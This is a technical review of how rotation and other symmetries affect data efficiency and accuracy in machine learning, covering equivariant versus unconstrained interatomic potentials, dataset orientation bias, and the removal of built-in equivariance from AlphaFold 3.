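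The task gets harder as n grows, because the sectors become narrower, so the built-in model also needs more examples at n = 12 than at n = 4. Adly therefore measured the saving as the number of examples the unconstrained model needs divided by the number the built-in model needs. The slope of the logarithm of this ratio against the logarithm of n is 1 in theory, so the saving should double whenever n doubles. The estimated slope was 1.28. At n = 12 the saving was 16-fold, against a theoretical 12-fold.

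This is weak evidence for the exact factor. The work is a single-author preprint that Adly describes as exploratory. Adly had planned to use the built-in model's slope alone as the main measure, but switched to the ratio after seeing the data. The 95% interval around 1.28 runs from 0.92 to 2.05, but this assumes that every entry in the table is exact. A smaller replication gave an estimate of only 0.47, with an interval from −0.63 to 1.72 that allows for differences between training runs and includes zero. In that replication the rate also depended on the accuracy target, falling from 0.96 at 70% accuracy to 0.14 at 85%.

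The training sets in the main experiment double in size at each step, so each measured ratio has to be a power of two. A repeat with finer steps, at three values of n, gave a rate of −0.82, with an interval from −4.82 to 1.71, which Adly calls inconclusive. The experiment suggests that a correct symmetry saves more data as the group grows, but it cannot establish whether the factor is |G| or, say, its square root.

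The control with the wrong rotation needed at least four times as many examples as the unconstrained network for n from 3 to 8, and it never reached the target at n = 12. So averaging alone does not explain the benefit of the built-in symmetry. At n = 4, the correct rotation is 90 degrees and the wrong one is 63 degrees, which can move a point from a sector labelled 1 into a sector labelled 0. For n of 3 or more, averaging over the wrongly rotated copies shrinks the wave cos(nθ) to between 10% and 18% of its strength. The network can still represent the labels, unlike a network whose symmetry rules them out, but it has to produce much stronger outputs to do so.

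Adly presents the harm from the wrong rotation as the study's cleanest finding, but the statistics support a narrower claim. The rate for the wrong rotation relative to no constraint was −0.77, with an interval that includes zero (−1.93 to 1.48). The interval for the comparison between the wrong rotation and the right one excludes zero (0.79 to 3.26).

The results on data augmentation depend on an unusual choice in training. The model trained on rotated copies never reached 80% accuracy when n was 3 or more, even where the unconstrained network needed only 50 examples. In the replication, Adly added a version that also averaged its outputs over the orbit at test time. This version had the same accuracy as the built-in model after every pass through the training data in all 245 comparable runs.

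The two models had to match, because training averaged the outputs on the n copies and compared only that average with the label. Once the test used the average too, both models did the same calculation. The failure without test-time averaging probably has the same cause, since training never required the output on a single copy to be right. The experiment did not test ordinary data augmentation, which compares each copy with the label separately. In Cohen and Welling's experiment with small photographs, ordinary augmentation closed most of the gap. Adly also notes that the match would not extend to networks such as group convolutions, which keep track of the rotations in their intermediate layers.

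Any saving here is in data rather than computation. The model with the symmetry built in runs its network n times per example, so if it needs 1/n as many examples, training takes about the same total computation.

### Symmetries that hold only roughly

Many real symmetries are approximate. The left and right sides of a medical scan, for example, are similar but not identical. Suppose there are 1,000 inputs in orbits of ten, the noise has variance 1, and the true values within an orbit vary slightly, with variance 0.01. With n examples, estimating each input's value separately gives an error of about 1,000/n. Pooling the labels within each orbit gives about 100/n + 0.01, where the second term is the error from treating unequal values as equal. With 10,000 examples, the error is 0.1 for separate estimates and 0.02 for pooling. The errors are equal at about 90,000 examples. With a million, they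 are 0.001 and 0.0101, so pooling is about ten times worse.

A soft bias avoids this choice. The learner can mix the orbit's mean with the input's own mean and give the input's own mean more weight as labels accumulate. With well-chosen weights, the mixture does at least as well as the better of the two methods at every sample size.

Petrache and Trivedi (2023), in *Approximation-Generalization Trade-offs under (Approximate) Group Equivariance*, prove a more general version of the trade-off. Their models respect only a share λ of the group's transformations. For a finite group and a large enough sample, if the model respects those transformations exactly, the part of their error bound that depends on λ is

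C²λ^(2/d_G) + C₁/√(nλ).

C and C₁ are constants, and d_G measures the group's dimension. As the designer imposes more symmetry, the left-hand term grows because the model may no longer be able to fit the target, while the right-hand term, which comes from the finite sample, shrinks. The sum is smallest at some intermediate λ, unless full symmetry is best. If d_G is 1, which is roughly right for a large set of rotations in a plane, the best λ is proportional to n^(−1/5). It halves when the sample grows 32-fold, so a larger sample favours imposing less symmetry, as in the pooling example.

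The bound is of little practical use for choosing λ. The constant C depends on how steeply the target varies, not on how far it departs from symmetry. The bound's minimum can therefore lie below full symmetry even for a perfectly symmetric target, where imposing full symmetry would not increase the error. Petrache and Trivedi do not expect the best λ to be sharp at this level of generality, and suggest that bounds for specific tasks could be much tighter.

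### When the data has a preferred orientation

A symmetry can hold exactly for the labels but not for the distribution of inputs. Turning a mug doesn't change its label, but photographs usually show it upright with the handle to one side. Lawrence and colleagues point out that proofs of the benefits of symmetry almost always assume that an input and its transformed copies are equally likely. If every object appeared in a single orientation, even the learner with separate estimates would need only one entry per orbit, and the factor |G| would disappear.

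To measure this bias, Lawrence and colleagues randomly rotated half of a dataset and trained a classifier to tell the rotated half from the rest. If the data had no preferred orientation, the classifier could do no better than 50% accuracy. It reached 98.3% on QM9, a collection of about 133,000 small molecules, and 93.9% on ModelNet40, a set of 12,311 three-dimensional computer models of objects in 40 categories. The molecules have no natural upright position, and the bias probably comes from the software that generated their coordinates.

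On ModelNet40, using the rotation symmetry lowered accuracy. A network trained on the original data classified 78.1% of the test objects correctly, compared with 62.0% for the same kind of network trained on rotated copies and 60.1% for a network with rotation invariance built in. Rotating an object does not change its category, but in this dataset an object's orientation helps to identify its category, and an invariant network cannot use that information.

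QM9 gave the opposite result, despite its stronger bias. The built-in model predicted the size of a molecule's dipole moment, which measures how unevenly its charge is spread, with an error of 0.131 debye, compared with 0.275 for the unconstrained model. Part of this difference may be due to the built-in model's different architecture. Training the unconstrained model on rotated copies, with its architecture unchanged, lowered the error only to 0.245.

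Lawrence and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference between the datasets. One is whether orientation helps predict the label. When they predicted the label from an estimate of the orientation alone, accuracy on ModelNet40 was 12.5%, compared with 8.9% after random rotation. On three properties of the QM9 molecules, the orientation estimate reduced the error by only 2% to 5%.

The other possible reason is that small parts of a molecule occur in many orientations even when whole molecules are aligned. The classifier that spotted rotated molecules 98.3% of the time succeeded on only 65.9% of small neighbourhoods taken from them. A network that processes local neighbourhoods could therefore still benefit from the symmetry, just as built-in rotations may have helped with upright photographs because their edges run in every direction. Lawrence and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis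 because they could not show that it causes the improvement.

Their analysis of linear regression helps explain when invariance hurts. With fewer weights than examples and no penalty on the weights, training on all transformed copies always lowers the expected error, however biased the orientations are. Averaging a trained model over the transformations is riskier, and can raise the error without limit if the inputs are far from symmetric. With more weights than examples, even training on transformed copies can raise the error. A feature that changes under rotation may be useful because it correlates with one that doesn't, and the rotated copies remove that correlation.

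Whether a model should discard orientation information depends on where it will be used. On ModelNet40, a network that classified 78.1% of aligned objects correctly got only 16.9% right when Lawrence and colleagues rotated the test objects at random. A network trained and tested on rotated copies scored 62.4%.

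## Interatomic potentials with rotation built in or learned

An interatomic potential is a function that gives the energy of a group of atoms from their positions and chemical elements. Chemists use them to simulate how molecules move and to predict which crystals are stable. Density functional theory, the standard quantum-mechanical method, calculates these energies accurately, but the computing time typically grows with the cube of the number of atoms. A neural network trained on its results gives nearly the same answers much faster.

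Researchers can build the energy's rotation symmetry into the network or let the network learn it from rotated copies of the training data. They disagree about which works better when data and computation are plentiful. One group found that networks with the symmetry built in improve much faster as computation grows, but another group trained a very large network without it and matched the best equivariant models.

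### Why forces rotate with the molecule

Simulations mostly need the force on each atom. The force on atom i is

fᵢ = −∂E/∂xᵢ,

which points in the direction in which moving the atom lowers the energy E fastest. The equivariance of the forces follows from the invariance of the energy. If E(Rx) = E(x) for a rotation R, differentiating both sides with respect to x gives Rᵀ∇E(Rx) = ∇E(x). Multiplying by −R then gives f(Rx) = R f(x), which is equivariance.

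If a network's energy is exactly invariant and it computes forces by differentiating that energy, the forces are exactly equivariant. They also conserve energy, because moving the atoms around and back to their starting positions takes no net work. Many recent models skip the differentiation and predict the forces as a separate output. This is two to three times as fast, according to Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026) in *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*, but the predicted forces need not conserve energy.

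### Building rotation into a network

Many of these models are message-passing networks. Each atom has a list of numbers called its features. In every layer, an atom receives a message from each neighbour within a cutoff distance, and the network averages these messages to update the atom's features. Averaging makes the order of the atoms irrelevant, and using only relative positions does the same for the molecule's location. Even models that researchers call unconstrained usually have these two symmetries built in, so the disagreement is over whether to build in rotational symmetry too.

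Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, compared four designs. Messages in their unconstrained network depend on the three coordinates of the vector between two atoms. Those coordinates change when the molecule rotates, so the network has to learn that the energy stays the same. GemNet-OC instead uses distances between atoms, angles between bonds, and the twist angles in chains of four atoms. Rotation changes none of these, so it cannot change anything the network computes from them alone.

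EGNN keeps vectors as well as plain numbers. It multiplies the vector to each neighbour by a number that depends only on invariant quantities such as distance, then adds the results. Suppose an atom has neighbours at (1, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0), and the network assigns the number 3 to a distance of 1 and the number 1 to a distance of 2. The sum is 3·(1, 0, 0) + 1·(0, 2, 0) = (3, 2, 0). After a quarter-turn about the z-axis, the neighbours are at (0, 1, 0) and (−2, 0, 0). The distances are the same, so the assigned numbers are too, and the sum is (−2, 3, 0), which is (3, 2, 0) after the same quarter-turn. The sum rotates with the atoms in this way whatever numbers the network learns to assign.

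eSEN adds quantities of higher order. A quantity of order ℓ has 2ℓ + 1 components. Plain numbers have order 0 and vectors have order 1, while a quantity of order 2 can describe how an atom's surroundings are stretched along different axes. Higher orders capture finer angular detail. For each order, a known matrix specifies how the components mix when the molecule rotates, and every layer combines them only in ways that respect this rule. Doing so directly is expensive. eSEN therefore turns each pair of atoms until the line between them lies along a fixed axis, which makes most of the terms zero, and turns the result back afterwards.

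### How error falls with compute

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh trained each design on 34 million electrically neutral molecules, in a single pass through the data, and measured the combined error in energies and forces on 27,000 others. They trained networks of many sizes and recorded the lowest error reached with each amount of compute. It closely followed a power law,

L(C) = F · C^(−γ),

where C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, F is a constant, and γ is the scaling exponent. Ten times as much compute multiplies the error by 10^(−γ).

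| Network | Treatment of rotation | Largest model (parameters) | Exponent γ | Fall in error with 10 times the compute | Compute needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | Learned | 79 million | 0.142 | 28% | 132 times |
| EGNN | Built in, with vectors | 63 million | 0.173 | 33% | 55 times |
| GemNet-OC | Built in, with distances and angles | 8.3 million | 0.255 | 44% | 15 times |
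| eSEN | Built in, with higher orders | 3.7 million | 0.403 | 60% | 5.6 times |

In these fits, eSEN's error falls more steeply than GemNet-OC's, but GemNet-OC has the lower error up to about 1.2 × 10^16 operations.

Equivariant networks often use GPUs less efficiently, so counting operations can understate how long they take to train. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh therefore also measured training time on identical GPUs, and the exponent still rose from the unconstrained network to the high-order one. The gap between the unconstrained network and eSEN also persisted on a dataset of 4 million structures that included electrolytes, metal complexes and biomolecules.

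The measured data exponent rose surprisingly far, from 0.31 for the unconstrained network to 0.75 for eSEN. In the kernel-regression bound of Tahmasebi and Jegelka, a continuous symmetry raises the data exponent s/(s + d/2) by lowering the dimension d. Thirty atoms have 90 coordinates, or 87 once translation is removed, and removing rotation lowers this to 84. With s = 2, the exponent in the bound rises by only about 3%. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh make the same point about dimensions and conclude that the result needs a new theory.

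Their own figures suggest that much of the effect comes from something other than exact symmetry. EGNN, GemNet-OC and eSEN all respect rotation exactly, yet their exponents range from 0.173 to 0.403. The exponent rises by only 0.031 from the unconstrained network to EGNN, but by 0.230 from EGNN to eSEN. One difference between EGNN and eSEN is how much angular detail they can represent. Raising the highest order in eSEN from 2 to 4 also raised the exponent, although both versions are equally symmetric.

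The designs differ in other ways too. The unconstrained network had five layers, because adding more made it worse, while EGNN and eSEN had twelve. GemNet-OC had four layers but used neighbours up to 10 ångströms away, compared with 6 for the others (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). The 95% interval for eSEN's exponent, 0.401 to 0.406, covers only the scatter in the fit. Fitting the same experiments a second way gave 0.392, with an interval from 0.342 to 0.451.

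### Penalising asymmetry

A soft alternative to building in rotational symmetry is to penalise a network for breaking it. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh added a term to the unconstrained network's training loss that measured the average error on five randomly rotated copies of each molecule, with the target forces rotated to match. The exponent relating error to compute did not change. Error fell slightly faster with more data but more slowly with more parameters, and they suggest that these two changes cancelled out. Processing each molecule now took six times as much compute, and they estimate that this raised the error at equal compute by about 29%.

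This penalty amounts to data augmentation, which does little when every example is new but matters when a network sees the same data repeatedly. Trained for 100 passes over 1% of the molecules, the unconstrained network without rotated copies eventually overfitted, and its error stopped following the power law. With rotated copies, its error followed the power law again, with the same exponent of about 0.14. eSEN kept its steeper exponent on the same small set, so its lead continued to grow with compute.

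A penalty on the network's internal features can do better than plain augmentation. Elhag, Raja and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance*, trained a transformer f together with a small second network T, which predicts how the transformer's features should change under a rotation g. The penalty for a molecule m is

‖f(g·m) − T(g, f(m))‖².

The first term comes from running the transformer on the rotated molecule, and the second from adjusting the original molecule's features. The transformer's features must therefore change predictably under rotation, but the researchers do not prescribe how.

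With a million training molecules, the penalised transformer had an average force error of 255 meV/Å (thousandths of an electronvolt per ångström), compared with 600 for the same transformer trained on rotated copies. Its energy error was 58 meV per atom, compared with 120. With 2 and 4 million molecules, the energy errors became similar, but the penalised transformer still had lower force errors. Elhag and colleagues also report results comparable to those of leading equivariant models after 80 passes through the data. When comparing dataset sizes, they fixed the number of passes but did not equalise compute. Calculating the penalty requires the features of both the original and the rotated molecule, so each pass takes more compute, and the comparison does not show whether the compute exponent improved.

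### The rigid-body study

An earlier experiment compared two networks that were much more alike. Prominent protein-structure models had already dropped built-in rotation when Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) tested its value on colliding objects in *Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?*. They simulated 400,000 scenes in which three to ten rigid objects fall and hit one another. The networks had to predict the objects' next positions from their positions at two moments.

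The two networks were a standard transformer and the Geometric Algebra Transformer. The latter has the same general layout, but its features transform with the scene under rotations, reflections and shifts. Both divided the objects' surfaces into small faces and ignored the order in which the faces were listed.

With a fixed compute budget and few distinct scenes, the equivariant transformer was far more accurate than the standard transformer. Training the standard transformer on transformed copies of the scenes closed this gap, as long as it made thousands of passes through the data.

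Brehmer and colleagues compared a standard and an equivariant transformer at compute budgets from 10^16 to 10^19 operations, with enough scenes that the networks almost never saw one twice. Augmentation makes no difference in that setting, but the equivariant transformer still had about half the error of the standard one at every budget. The scaling exponents were 0.268 for the standard transformer and 0.236 for the equivariant one, with overlapping 95% intervals (0.213 to 0.284 and 0.212 to 0.267).

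At an exponent of 0.268, halving the error takes about 13 times as much compute, which is a large advantage for the equivariant transformer. But compute here is an idealised count of operations. Two models with the same count could differ by up to a factor of ten in actual training time, and the equivariant transformer used the chips inefficiently. Much of its advantage may therefore disappear in practice unless engineers optimise the code.

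Here symmetry lowered the error by a roughly constant factor, whereas in the molecular experiments the exponent changed. The two transformers share a layout, so comparing them isolates the effect of symmetry better than comparing a five-layer network with eSEN. The result is consistent with the view that exact symmetry lowers error by a constant factor and that eSEN's steep exponent comes largely from its angular detail. But each study covers a single task, so the difference between their results could also come from the physics involved.

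### A large model that learns rotation

Bigi and colleagues trained a 730-million-parameter potential without built-in rotational symmetry. Their architecture, PET, passes messages between atoms and runs a transformer over each atom's neighbourhood. They trained it on randomly rotated and inverted structures. The model predicted forces directly for ten passes through a large materials dataset, then computed them by differentiation for five more. A final pass used a combination of datasets.

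Bigi and colleagues tested PET on Matbench Discovery, a benchmark that measures how well models predict which candidate crystals are stable. Its main score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the proportion of crystals labeled stable that really are and the proportion of stable crystals that the model finds. PET scored 0.924, compared with 0.925 for eSEN, the best openly available model at the time. On a separate measure of error in predicted heat conduction, PET scored 0.119, lower than the equivariant model NequIP at 0.125 and eSEN at 0.170.

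A separate 190-million-parameter PET model had lower energy errors than eSEN on all seven parts of the test set for SPICE, a dataset of small molecules, peptides and water. On molecules from the PubChem database, for example, PET's error was 0.09 meV per atom, compared with 0.15 for eSEN. PET's force errors were lower on five parts and higher on two, water and amino acids in water. PET needed 300 passes through the data, three times as many as eSEN, but it runs faster. Bigi and colleagues estimate from running speeds that the two models took about the same compute to train, though they had no training times for eSEN to check this.

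PET did less well against eSEN when both models were smaller. A 14-million-parameter PET had lower energy errors than the small eSEN on only three of the seven parts, and lower force errors on only one. PET gained more from its increase in size, the opposite of what one would expect from Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's exponents. But the increases in compute were not matched, so these results do not give an exponent for either model.

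Most of the training that teaches a model rotation seems to be needed only once. Starting from a PET model already trained on the large materials dataset, Bigi and colleagues needed about 30 passes to adapt it to a dataset more than 1,000 times smaller. Training from scratch took 700 or more passes and gave twice the error. They suggest that adapting is quick because the network has already learned the symmetry, but it has also learned a lot of chemistry, which may contribute.

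### What separates the two results

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured how quickly error falls for models small enough to train on a single chip, while Bigi and colleagues compared finished models from different teams, trained with many passes through the data. Two finished models can tie even if their errors fall with different exponents, and an exponent measured on small models may not hold for larger ones.

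The unconstrained networks also had little in common. In Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's network, each message combines information from only two atoms, while PET's transformer can relate all of an atom's neighbours within one layer. If PET had the simpler network's scaling exponent, it would fall another factor of six behind eSEN with every thousandfold increase in compute. Its tie with eSEN suggests it scales better than that, unless it was trained with vastly more compute. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also tried a plain transformer, but its learning soon stalled. They fed atomic coordinates directly into it, whereas Elhag and colleagues centred each molecule first and trained transformers of up to 302 million parameters.

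Rotation averaging explains little of the difference. For Matbench Discovery, Bigi and colleagues averaged PET's predictions over a grid of rotations. Without the averaging, the proportion of crystals it classified correctly fell only from 97.7% to 97.5%, and its error on heat conduction did not change. When Ngo and Ravanbakhsh averaged their unconstrained network over 32 rotations, it improved only slightly, and the exponent for model size stayed the same.

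Researchers could settle the question by training PET and eSEN on the same data at many model sizes, up to hundreds of millions of parameters, and comparing their errors after equal training time. Both models would need equally careful tuning, and any comparison of running speeds would have to include the time that rotation averaging adds to PET.

A different experiment could separate the effect of exact symmetry from that of angular detail by giving an unconstrained network higher-order inputs. Domina, Abbott and colleagues (2026) did this on a small scale in *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries*. They trained PET to predict the order-8 components of a molecule's electron density, which vary rapidly with direction. After 2,000 passes, the standard version had learned nothing and predicted zeros. Its inputs describe the direction to each neighbour as a plain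 vector, so they replaced them with inputs that include higher orders. The network still failed with inputs up to order 2, but it learned the target with inputs up to order 4 or 8. This modified network still had no built-in rotation. If its compute exponent were close to eSEN's, angular detail would be the better explanation for the steep curve.

### Which symmetries a network can learn from copies

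Researchers who leave rotation out of a potential still build in translation and permutation. Bigi and colleagues explain this by estimating how many transformed copies of a structure would be needed to cover each symmetry. They assume that a potential changes noticeably when atoms move by about 0.1 ångström, so the copies must be about that far apart.

Inversion, which flips every atom through a central point, needs only one extra copy, for a total of 2. The rotation estimate uses an atom 4 ångströms from the centre of its neighbourhood. The atom can lie anywhere on a sphere with an area of 4π × 4² ≈ 201 square ångströms, and dividing this by 0.1² gives about 20,000 copies. Translation in a periodic crystal with a cubic cell 10 ångströms wide needs (10/0.1)³, or a million, copies. Without a repeating cell, the number is infinite. Permutation of 30 neighbouring atoms needs 30!, or about 2.7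 × 10^32, copies.

Inversion is clearly easy to learn from transformed copies of the data, but permutation clearly requires too many copies. The figure for rotation looks too low because it counts only the positions of one atom on the sphere. With that atom fixed, the rest of the neighbourhood can still turn about the axis through it, which multiplies the count by 2π × 4/0.1 ≈ 250. The full count is then about 5 million, more than for translation in the periodic cell, so the number of copies cannot by itself explain why networks learn rotation but have translation built in.

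Bigi and colleagues give other, more convincing reasons. Large datasets contain similar groups of atoms in many orientations, so they cover much of the rotation symmetry without including every rotated copy of each structure. A network trained on a limited range of coordinates would also fail on atoms outside that range. Building in translation symmetry requires almost nothing extra, since a network that treats atoms as interacting only with their neighbours usually works with relative positions anyway. When Ngo and Ravanbakhsh removed translation symmetry from their unconstrained network, its accuracy dropped.

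### How exact the learned symmetry is

A network that learns rotational symmetry from rotated copies of its training data respects it only approximately. Domina and colleagues measured how far the predictions depart from exact symmetry by rotating each test structure many ways, running the network on each version, and turning every prediction back to the original orientation. The symmetry error is the standard deviation of these turned-back predictions, which would all be the same for an equivariant network.

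A PET model was trained for 2,000 passes on diverse molecules and materials. The median ratio of a structure's symmetry error to the model's total error against the quantum-mechanical reference was 10% for energy, 31% for directly predicted forces and 26% for directly predicted stress (how strongly a crystal's cell is being squeezed or sheared).

These ratios help explain why averaging over rotations improves accuracy so little. By Elesedy and Zaidi's identity, averaging reduces the mean squared error by exactly the mean square of the asymmetric part. If that part is 10% of the error, averaging removes 1% of the squared error and lowers the error itself by about 0.5%. If it is 31%, the error falls by about 5%. These figures are rough because the median ratio does not describe every structure.

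Domina and colleagues also tracked the symmetry during training. For about the first 20 passes, the predicted forces barely rotated when the structure did. The network then changed abruptly, and its predicted forces began to behave like vectors. The direction-dependent part of the stress appeared only after about 200 passes, and the network had still not fully learned it by the end of training. Retraining just the final layer with a penalty on asymmetry halved the symmetry error in the stress and raised the prediction error by less than 1%.

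Small asymmetries can matter more than average errors suggest. To find a crystal's stable shape, a program moves the atoms until the forces vanish, so even a slight false force can shift the result. Bigi and colleagues did this for 256,963 crystals. With forces obtained by differentiation, 70% of the final structures kept their original symmetry to within 0.01 ångström, compared with 16% for directly predicted forces. At a looser tolerance of 0.1 ångström, the figures were 88% and 81%, so most of the distortions were tiny. Averaging the direct predictions over rotations and inversions raised their figure at the tighter tolerance from 16% to 77%. A distortion can also be physically correct. For example, a perfectly symmetric titanium crystal can be unstable, but an exactly equivariant model cannot deform it.

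In simulations of moving atoms, the main danger is a small error that always pushes in the same direction. Bigi and colleagues recommend randomly rotating the structure at every time step so that these errors tend to cancel. This adds almost no computation, because the network still runs only once per step.

A potential can be accurate on held-out structures and still have such failures, so it is useful to test for them directly. Hänseroth and Dreßler (2026), in *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials*, applied fourteen checks to 64 trained potentials. Each check tests for a property that the true energy must have, so it needs no quantum-mechanical calculation for comparison. Models with similar reported accuracy differed by two orders of magnitude in how well they satisfied the checks. For one potential, further training reduced the errors on reference data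 but damaged the energy function until simulations failed.

Their rotation check turns a small cluster of atoms and compares the energies and forces. Equivariant models show no discrepancy beyond rounding error, while models that learned rotation show a measurable one. But many equivariant models build in only rotations and leave reflections to be learned. To test reflections, Hänseroth and Dreßler use a crystal in which mirror symmetry forbids a certain shear stress. A model that predicts even a little of that stress can slowly skew the crystal's cell during a simulation. Averaging the predicted stress over the crystal and its mirror image removes the error to within rounding error, but doubles the computation.

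## AlphaFold 3 and the removal of built-in rotation

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape. Folding models predict the positions of its atoms from the order of the amino acids. In AlphaFold 2, which Google's DeepMind published in 2021, the part of the network that places the atoms is built to work the same way whatever the protein's position and orientation. AlphaFold 3 (2024) does not have this property built in, yet it predicts proteins more accurately and also covers DNA, RNA and drug-like molecules.

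Folding models depend less on rotational symmetry than interatomic potentials do, because their main input is a sequence of letters, which has no orientation. A predicted structure is also equally correct whichever way it faces. Rotation matters only in layers that process coordinates, such as those that refine a rough structure step by step.

### Frames and invariant point attention

*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes a network with two stages. The first, the trunk, compares the protein's sequence with those of related proteins and computes a list of numbers for each residue and each pair of residues. The second, the structure module, turns these numbers into coordinates. It gives each residue i a frame Tᵢ, consisting of a position and an orientation, which converts coordinates measured from that residue into coordinates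 for the whole protein. All frames start at the same point with the same orientation, and the module then adjusts them over several rounds.

In each round, the residues exchange information through invariant point attention, a form of attention in which the weights also depend on geometry. Residue i produces a query point q in its own frame, and residue j produces a key point k in its own frame. The weight falls as the squared distance

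‖Tᵢq − Tⱼk‖²

grows. If a rotation and shift T moves the whole protein, the two points become TTᵢq and TTⱼk, and the distance between them stays the same. Residue j also sends a point v, which arrives in residue i's coordinates as Tᵢ⁻¹Tⱼv. After the move this is (TTᵢ)⁻¹TTⱼv, which is again Tᵢ⁻¹Tⱼv. The result is therefore invariant. The module uses it to compute each residue's next step and applies that step within the residue's own frame, so the updated structure turns with T.

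For example, in two dimensions, suppose residue A sits at (0, 0) with no rotation and has the query point (2, 0). Residue B sits at (2, 1), turned a quarter-turn anticlockwise, and has the key point (−1, 0) in its own frame. The quarter-turn takes (−1, 0) to (0, −1), and adding B's position gives (2, 0), so the points coincide. If the whole protein then rotates a quarter-turn anticlockwise about the origin, A's query point moves to (0, 2). B is now at (−1, 2) and has made a half-turn in total, which puts its key point at (1, 0) + (−1, 2) = (0, 2), so the points still coincide.

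The training loss is also independent of orientation. It aligns each predicted frame with the corresponding true frame and measures how far the predicted atoms then are from their true positions. The alignment uses only rotations and shifts, so a mirror image of the right structure still gets a large loss. Jumper and colleagues identify this loss as the main reason that AlphaFold 2 gets handedness right.

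### What happened without the module

At CASP14, a blind contest held in 2020, AlphaFold 2 had a median backbone error of 0.96 ångström, against 2.8 for the next best method. In *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*, Bouatta, Sorger and AlQuraishi (2021) named equivariance as one of four features central to this success. Jumper and colleagues had meanwhile published an ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a system to measure how much each contributes. It covered 87 protein domains from the contest and 2,261 other protein chains.

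AlQuraishi, who had reviewed the AlphaFold 2 paper, discussed the ablation that summer in a blog post, *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper*. He called it shocking that removing invariant point attention made so little difference. Accuracy stayed nearly the same as long as the network kept recycling, which means feeding its output back through all its layers up to three more times. Removing both lowered accuracy considerably. AlQuraishi also wrote that removing recycling alone does little, which would make invariant point attention an efficient substitute for recycling. That claim is doubtful, since a reader replied that the published chart shows a large fall in accuracy when only recycling is removed.

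The ablation suggests that the trunk had already computed most of the structure, but it does not test whether a network can learn rotation from examples. Without the module, AlphaFold 2 computes the whole structure directly from its list of numbers for each residue. This network hardly processes coordinates, so it has little rotation to learn. It can output the structure in whatever orientation training settles on, because the loss is the same for any orientation.

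### Raw coordinates and random rotations

Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, replaced the structure module with a diffusion model, the kind used in many image generators. During training, the program adds random noise to the true coordinates of the atoms, and the network learns to recover them. It has to learn local details such as bond angles when the noise is small, and the overall shape when the noise is large. To predict a structure, it starts from pure noise and removes the noise in steps.

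AlphaFold 3's diffusion model has no frames and no equivariant layers. The training program rotates and shifts the structures at random, a form of data augmentation that replaces the hard constraint with a soft bias. Each step of initial training uses 256 inputs, with 48 noisy copies of each. AlphaFold 3 keeps a large trunk that processes pairs of residues or atoms, with 48 blocks that work much as they did in AlphaFold 2. These pairs describe relations within the molecule, which do not depend on its orientation, so the loss of equivariance mainly affects the diffusion model.

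Abramson and colleagues give several reasons for the change. Simplifying AlphaFold 2's structure module had reduced accuracy only modestly. Frames and side-chain angles suit amino acids, which all share the same backbone, but become complicated for arbitrary molecules. AlphaFold 2 also needed carefully tuned penalties during training to keep its structures chemically plausible. Each structure a diffusion model produces is sharply defined even when the overall arrangement is uncertain, so AlphaFold 3 could drop those penalties.

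The main accuracy test for small molecules was PoseBusters, a set of 428 structures of proteins bound to ligands, such as drugs. A prediction succeeds if the ligand's root-mean-square error is below 2 ångströms after alignment of the binding pockets. AlphaFold 3 succeeded far more often than Vina, a standard docking program (p = 2 × 10⁻¹³), even though Vina used information from the solved structure. It was also significantly more accurate than its predecessor on single proteins and pairs of proteins. It did less well on attached sugars, placing 46.1% of single sugar units and 42.1% of larger sugar groups correctly. On ten RNA structures from a later contest, it was less accurate than the best entry, which had help from human experts.

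The trunk, the training data and the method of generating coordinates all changed at the same time, so these gains don't show that removing equivariance improves accuracy. Abramson and colleagues claim only that the architecture does not need equivariance. AlphaFold 3's success is good evidence for that, particularly since experimental protein structures are scarce compared with photographs or text.

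### Wrong handedness and overlapping atoms

Many molecules come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. A carbon atom bonded to four different groups has this property, called chirality, and the two forms of a drug can have different effects in the body. Although AlphaFold 3 is given a reference structure with the correct handedness, 4.4% of its PoseBusters predictions had the wrong handedness. In one, it predicted the alpha form of a sugar acid when the crystal contained the beta form, which differs at a single carbon.

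A network with exact rotation symmetry could still make this error, because rotating a molecule does not change its handedness. Let a, b and c be the vectors from a carbon atom to three of its neighbours. The sign of a · (b × c) gives the handedness. For (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) the product is 1, and it stays 1 however the molecule turns. Reflection changes the first vector to (−1, 0, 0) and the product to −1, but leaves every distance between the atoms unchanged. A network that computed everything from distances alone could therefore not distinguish the two mirror-image forms.

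One way to prevent the error is to start from a ligand with the correct handedness and allow only twists about its bonds, which do not change the handedness of its carbon atoms. AlphaFold 2 used twist angles this way for the side chains of amino acids. But it did not predict ligands, so the 4.4% error rate is not an increase from an earlier rate.

AlphaFold 3 instead relies on choosing among several attempts. For each PoseBusters structure, Abramson and colleagues ran the model with five random seeds and drew five samples from each, giving 25 predictions. They ranked these by the model's confidence score, which they divided by 100 if the ligand had the wrong handedness or overlapped the protein. A prediction with either flaw can therefore normally rank first only if all 25 are flawed. If every sample had the same independent chance of a flaw, that chance would have to be 88% for all 25 to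 be flawed in 4.4% of cases. More probably, the model gets most ligands right on most attempts and a few wrong nearly every time, in which case drawing more samples would help little.

The other chemical error Abramson and colleagues report is overlapping atoms. In some complexes made of identical chains, whole chains overlapped. Penalising overlaps in the ranking made them rarer, and almost all those that remained were in complexes with more than 100 nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA) and more than 2,000 residues. This error is also unrelated to rotation, since rotating a structure does not change which atoms overlap.

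AlphaFold 3 also tends to predict compact structure for stretches of protein that have no fixed shape. Abramson and colleagues attribute this to the switch to a generative model. They greatly reduced it by also training the model on predictions from AlphaFold-Multimer, a version of AlphaFold 2 for protein complexes. In those predictions, such stretches appear as long, loose loops.

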